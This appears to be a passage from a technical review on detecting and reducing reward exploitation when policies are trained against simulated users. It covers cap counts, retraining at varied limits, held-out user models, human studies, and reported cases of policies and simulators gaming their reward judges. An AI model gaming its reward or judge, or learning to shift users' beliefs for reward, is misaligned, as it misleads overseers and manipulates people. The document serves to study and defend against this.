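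| Data | Simple policy | *DARLR* method | Trained on the test rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand (videos) | 4.9 | 29.2 | 28.6 |
| KuaiRec (videos) | 4.2 | 27.4 | 23.6 |
| Coat (clothes) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Yahoo (music) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

In the clothing and music collections, all twelve methods compared, even the crudest, reached the cap in every session. Items in these collections seldom share a category, so the simulated users almost never leave early. The cap did limit the total reward, since one more item would have added to it. But the policies did nothing special to reach the cap, so reaching a limit does not show that a policy has exploited anything.

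With videos, the simple policy repeated categories and lost its users after four or five videos, while the best methods learned to avoid repetition and kept them almost to the cap. *ROLeR* (2024) also reports that session lengths under the best methods converged to the upper bound of 30. But an average length doesn't show how many sessions reached the cap. An average of 29.2 could mean that 20% of sessions lasted 30 steps and the rest 29, or that 97% lasted 30 steps and the rest ended almost at once.

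In two cases, total reward peaked before sessions reached the maximum length, at least on average. On KuaiRec, the policy trained on the test rewards kept users for about four fewer videos than the *DARLR* method but earned a higher total (36.7 against 35.2) because it chose better videos. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) also describes a method that earned the highest total on KuaiRand without reaching the maximum length.

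The 2023 study varied one of its limits, the number of recent videos that the exit rule checks for repetition. When the rule checked only the latest video, other methods could beat the one the paper proposes. When it checked more than three, the proposed method beat all the others. The patience assumed of users therefore determined which method looked best, and the researchers did not estimate it from records of people leaving. *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, published in October 2026, still uses the 30-step cap and an exit rule based on repetition, and notes that its results measure performance in a simulated environment, not the engagement of live users.

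Si and Wei's experiment with patience in KuaiSim comes closest to testing whether policies adapt when a limit changes. When they raised the maximum session length, the recommenders' sessions also got longer, but these simulated users were so easy to please that keeping sessions close to the limit took little skill.

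## Finding and reducing exploitation at the limit

A designer can run four checks to test whether a policy is exploiting a limited user model. One needs only the records of simulated sessions, and the others require new training runs or a second user model.

### Counting steps at the limit

The designer first counts how often the simulated user's reaction comes within a set margin of the limit, such as 10%. The margin is essential with smooth saturation, because the reaction then approaches the limit but never reaches it.

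The program should also record the reaction the unrestricted model would have produced. Under a per-step cap of 0.05, the invented user's faulty item and an excellent article that really moves readers by 0.05 are both recorded as 0.05. Their unrestricted values are 0.40 and 0.05, which shows that the faulty item is the one to investigate.

The count needs a comparison, such as the same count for an untrained policy or for real users. If a limit on session length is set at the 99th percentile of human sessions, about 1% of real sessions reach it. If a policy brings 20% of simulated sessions to that limit, either it has found something unusual or the simulated users are too easy to keep engaged, like the simulated clothing and music customers who stayed until the cap under every method. The count also misses any exploit that works below the limit.

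### Retraining with a looser and a tighter limit

The second check is to retrain the policy under several values of the limit. The table shows this for the invented user, who sees 50 items.

| Per-step cap | Best total reward | Total with ordinary items only | Steps at the cap under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 43.50 | 43.50 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 47.25 | 43.50 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 48.50 | 43.50 | 5 |
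| 0.25 | 49.25 | 43.50 | 2 |
| None | 49.40 | 43.50 | – |

Doubling the cap from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the best total from 47.25 to 48.50, but a policy that uses only ordinary items stays at 43.50. The extra reward must therefore come from items with larger effects than ordinary ones. The first check isn't enough to catch this. As the cap loosens, the fault becomes more valuable, but the policy needs fewer steps at the cap and so spends fewer there, as the last column shows.

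The designer must retrain the policy at each cap setting, because running the old policy under a new cap can hide the problem. Suppose each faulty item has a 2% chance of driving the user away. Under the 0.05 cap, the best policy avoids faulty items, and it would still earn 43.50 if the designer removed the cap. A policy retrained without the cap would use one faulty item and earn 48.23.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and each setting needs several runs because small gains are hard to detect. The increase from 47.25 to 48.50 is less than 3%, which could be smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. Real systems also have no list of ordinary items, so a designer could instead compare with a policy restricted to items whose effects on people are known from experiments.

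Even a clear result shows only that the limit is binding, because the table would look the same if the "faulty" item were a documentary that really did change people's minds. A flat curve can't rule out exploitation, because the policy may be using a reaction that the limit doesn't restrict, such as the simulated sales customers' false interest.

### Looking for growth elsewhere

Tightening a limit can cause displacement, so the designer should also take policies trained with and without the limit and compare them on everything it does not restrict, including the number of sessions, the mix of items, the length of messages and any other beliefs the user model stores. In the invented supplement sale, the designer would notice that the customer's trust had risen.

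This comparison can't detect growth in something the user model doesn't record. It also misses an exploit that the policy was already using in full before the limit, because its use can't grow. Totals can also hide changes in timing, and the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment got its influence from timing.

False alarms are likely as well. If a designer compares 100 unaffected quantities at the usual 5% significance level, about five will seem to have changed. Repeating the comparison with new training runs removes most of these false alarms.

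### Testing on a user model built differently

The fourth check is to test the policy on a user model it did not train with. This exposed the agent in *LOGIGEN* that had adapted to one language model's way of replying. The check can work even when the designer doesn't know what the exploit is.

The second user model should differ from the first in more than a setting. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents trained with simulated users who gave complete information. The agents' success rate fell by about 11 percentage points when the researchers masked part of what the users knew or said. This is a useful test of one weakness, but the two kinds of user otherwise share their quirks, and the paper notes that other simulators and users who naturally give incomplete information remain untested. Didi's held-out simulators were likewise too similar to the training ones to expose the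 error they shared.

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on user models of different kinds, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with a role-playing model | Trained with a model fine-tuned on real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned model, from separate data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

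The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user, but the one trained on role-play falls about ten points behind with either fine-tuned user. The check therefore ranks the assistants in the same order as the study with people did.

But it would have misled a designer who compared the role-play-trained assistant only with its untrained version. The trained assistant gained about 12 points with both fine-tuned users, although people liked it no better than the untrained one. One possible reason is that it learned to produce responses that the scoring models rate highly, since the same models had supplied its reward in training. A designer should therefore change the judge as well as the simulated user.

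For belief change, the choice of test user matters even more. *MIMESIS* includes a persuasion task in which an agent earns reward when the simulated user's stance shifts. An agent trained with the MIMESIS simulator scored 63.5 with one test user and 13.1 with another. An agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user became less persuasive than it was before training, and this held for all eight test users that produced usable results. The ninth, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the role, and the environment recorded each refusal as a reward of zero, so the scores alone would suggest that this user was impossible to persuade.

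### Cumulative and joint limits

If the checks point to an exploit that consists of many small steps, an obvious remedy is a cumulative limit. If the designer keeps the per-step cap of 0.05 and also limits the invented user's total change to 0.10 per session, the opinion can rise no higher than 0.60. Faulty items then earn 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 for each of the remaining 48 items, a total of 29.85. Ordinary items earn 29.70, so the advantage of the fault shrinks from 3.75 to 0.15.

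However, the limit also reduces the ordinary policy's reward by 13.80, or nearly a third. The opinion reaches 0.60 after five ordinary items, and after that nothing the policy shows makes any difference. If real people's opinions keep rising, the policy can't learn how to serve them in the remaining 45 steps.

A limit per session also doesn't restrict the number of sessions. If the allowance resets each session and the opinion carries over, the opinion still reaches 1 after five sessions. The faulty item's advantage remains small when sessions are long. But if the same 50 items are spread over 25 sessions of two items each, two faulty items use exactly the 0.10 allowance, and the totals return to 47.25 and 43.50. To prevent this, the user model has to track changes across sessions, and the designer needs data on how far opinions move over weeks or months.

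A joint limit addresses cases where a policy raises one quantity because another is limited. In the supplement sale, limiting belief alone still allowed a purchase probability of about 40%. If the designer instead limits the combined rise in belief and trust to 0.10, the best plan reaches about 30%, compared with 25% at the start. To set such a limit, the designer needs records of both quantities in the same people, because separate records don't show how often large rises occur together. The policy may still raise a third quantity that the limit doesn't cover, such as a sense of urgency.

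### Random limits and early penalties

A designer can also draw each simulated user's limit at random. Robotics researchers similarly vary properties such as friction in simulation so that a robot doesn't come to depend on one exact value. Suh and colleagues cite this method as a precedent for training with varied users.

Random caps alone would not stop the invented policy from choosing faulty items. With a cap of 0.02, a faulty item works as well as an ordinary one, and with any looser cap it works better, so the policy never loses by choosing it. If a third of users have a cap of 0.02, a third 0.05 and a third 0.10, faulty items earn 46.42 on average, against 43.50 for ordinary ones.

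Randomness deters the policy only if pushing the wrong user carries a penalty. Suppose some users leave for good after their first faulty item and the rest never leave. The policy can't distinguish them in advance, but it can safely push anyone who stays after the first faulty item further. With the 0.05 cap, the exploit remains advantageous until about 8% of users are the kind who leave. By comparison, an independent 2% risk of leaving at each faulty item was enough to remove it. A trait fixed for each user may be more realistic, but it deters the policy less.

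A penalty that starts below the limit pushes the policy toward smaller reactions. For the invented user, it could start at 0.02, the effect of an ordinary item. A faulty item capped at 0.05 exceeds that threshold by 0.03. One faulty item at the start of the session adds 0.71 to later reward, so the penalty must be about 24 per unit of excess to cancel that gain. An excellent article that really moved readers by 0.05 would incur the same penalty, and the policy would learn to avoid it too.

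### Repairing the response

The most direct remedy is to correct the faulty reaction. If the designer changes the faulty item's effect from 0.40 to 0.02, the best total is 43.50, and the cap is no longer needed to contain the fault. This leaves real reactions unchanged. But the designer must first find the fault and know what the right reaction is. Sim2Rec's filters left out the drivers with implausible responses, which made it unnecessary to know the right ones.

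Researchers usually cannot correct one reaction of a language-model user in isolation, so they retrain the whole model to behave more like people. *MIMESIS* did this with 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported the thoughts behind their messages. GPT-5.6 identified 13 patterns of behavior in these conversations, the most common being to judge an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. The simulator learned the patterns by practicing them in customer-service scenarios, where it was rewarded for showing the assigned behavior at a suitable moment, sounding natural and keeping to the facts. A third of the scenarios assigned no behavior, so that the simulator would not become difficult all the time.

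The simulator came closer than GPT-5.5 to human customers on one measure that matters for training, the agent's success rate. The same agent's success rate with the simulator differed from its rate with people by 0.069 on average across levels of task difficulty, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Agents trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5 with the nine unseen user models, against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. But *MIMESIS* acknowledges that the benefit to human users is untested and that simulators from different companies may share biases.

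Retraining can also introduce new artifacts. In one scenario, a customer who dislikes sharing personal information wants to exchange a lamp. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave them. The larger MIMESIS simulator kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. An agent trained with many such customers might learn to give up on identity checks that real people would complete.

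Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to correct even small errors. Let *e* be the largest average gap, at any turn, between the simulator's distribution of replies and people's, and let *R* be the largest possible reward per turn. Over *H* turns, the policy's expected reward in simulation can differ from its reward with people by at most

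*R*·*e*·*H*(*H* + 1)/2

The factor *H*(*H* + 1)/2 is 15 for five turns and 1,275 for fifty, so an error that is tolerable in short conversations can become serious in long ones. The factor comes from an upper bound, and the actual difference may be far smaller.

In their experiments, an assistant trained with an uncalibrated simulator became worse at editing documents. Its score for matching the target text fell from 32.2 to 26.1, whereas training with a calibrated simulator raised it to 34.6. On mathematics problems, the calibrated version scored 91.5% against 89.3%, but the uncalibrated result varied by 3.4 points between runs. The term "calibrated" is generous, because the method is meant to use human conversations but a larger language model played the user in the calibration data. The simulator therefore learned to resemble another simulator, and the "proxy human" in the comparison was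 also a simulator.

A simulator trained to seem human can exploit its reward. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares a simulated reply with the real person's and rates from 1 to 7 which seems more human. In early experiments, the simulator learned to produce replies that the judge found more human than the real ones. The researchers then capped the reward so that ratings above 5 earned nothing extra. When 360 people later made the same comparison, they chose the simulated chat message over the real one 57% of the time. This is evidence that the text was convincing, but a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the simulator may still have been exaggerating traits that people take as signs of a human writer.

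Gul and colleagues had a similar problem with a judge that learned to tell simulated conversations from real ones. When they trained the judge only once, the simulator could become easier to distinguish from people. They prevented this by retraining the judge as the simulator changed, though real users still scored well above every simulator.

Suh and colleagues' study remains the strongest evidence that a more realistic simulator helps people. Its participants preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned user model. That improvement may not last, because further training can lead the assistant into conversations unlike those in the user model's data. The researchers suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns. Like Didi's short training runs, this limits the build-up of errors, but the assistant may never learn tactics whose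 benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question. Another suggestion is to collect new human conversations as the assistant changes, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Asking people

None of the four checks can establish whether a suspicious reaction is an artifact or a genuine susceptibility. A small study with consenting participants can often settle this if the tactic has a harmless version.

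Suppose the invented user's faulty item is an article that opens with a quiz, and the simulator predicts the quiz will raise agreement with the article by 0.40. The designer could write articles on a trivial question, such as which of two imaginary logos looks better, and randomly give participants a version with or without the quiz. Participants would know the study concerns persuasion, and the designer would explain the tactic afterward. If the quiz makes almost no difference, the predicted reaction is probably an artifact, and the designer can use the measured effect in the repair.

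The comparison version has to match the suspected tactic in everything except the feature under test. The image recognition study *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* is a good model. Researchers slightly altered pictures so that several neural networks misclassified them, then showed the pictures briefly to people. The control pictures had the same changes flipped upside down, which kept their overall strength but largely destroyed their effect on the networks. People chose the networks' wrong answer more often with the original changes than with the flipped ones, so they shared some of the networks' vulnerability to these changes.

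A poorly designed experiment can create false agreement. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's apparent agreement with neural networks on misleading images depended on which images and answer options the researchers chose, and dropped to near chance once they controlled for these factors. A persuasion study could go wrong in the same way if its answer options hinted at the expected response.

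The size of the study determines how small a difference it can detect. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 0.20, two groups of 100 are enough to measure the effect of the quiz to within about 0.055, which is ample for ruling out an effect of 0.40. Once the cap is in place, the important distinction is between an effect of 0.05 and one of 0.02, which would take about 700 people per group to detect. Suh and colleagues needed at least 90 participants and 450 choices per pair of assistants to measure preferences to within about four percentage points.

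A small study may also miss a susceptible minority. If 2% of people react by 0.40 and nobody else reacts, the average effect is 0.008, and a group of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no susceptible person. A designer concerned about such people has to recruit them deliberately and take more care over consent and possible harm. Testing a harmless topic can also give misleading results, since people may give up an opinion about logos far more easily than one about politics or their health.

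If people react as the simulator predicted, the designer should keep that reaction in the user model so that later tests can still reveal policies that exploit it. The designer must then change either the reward or the tactics the policy is allowed to use.
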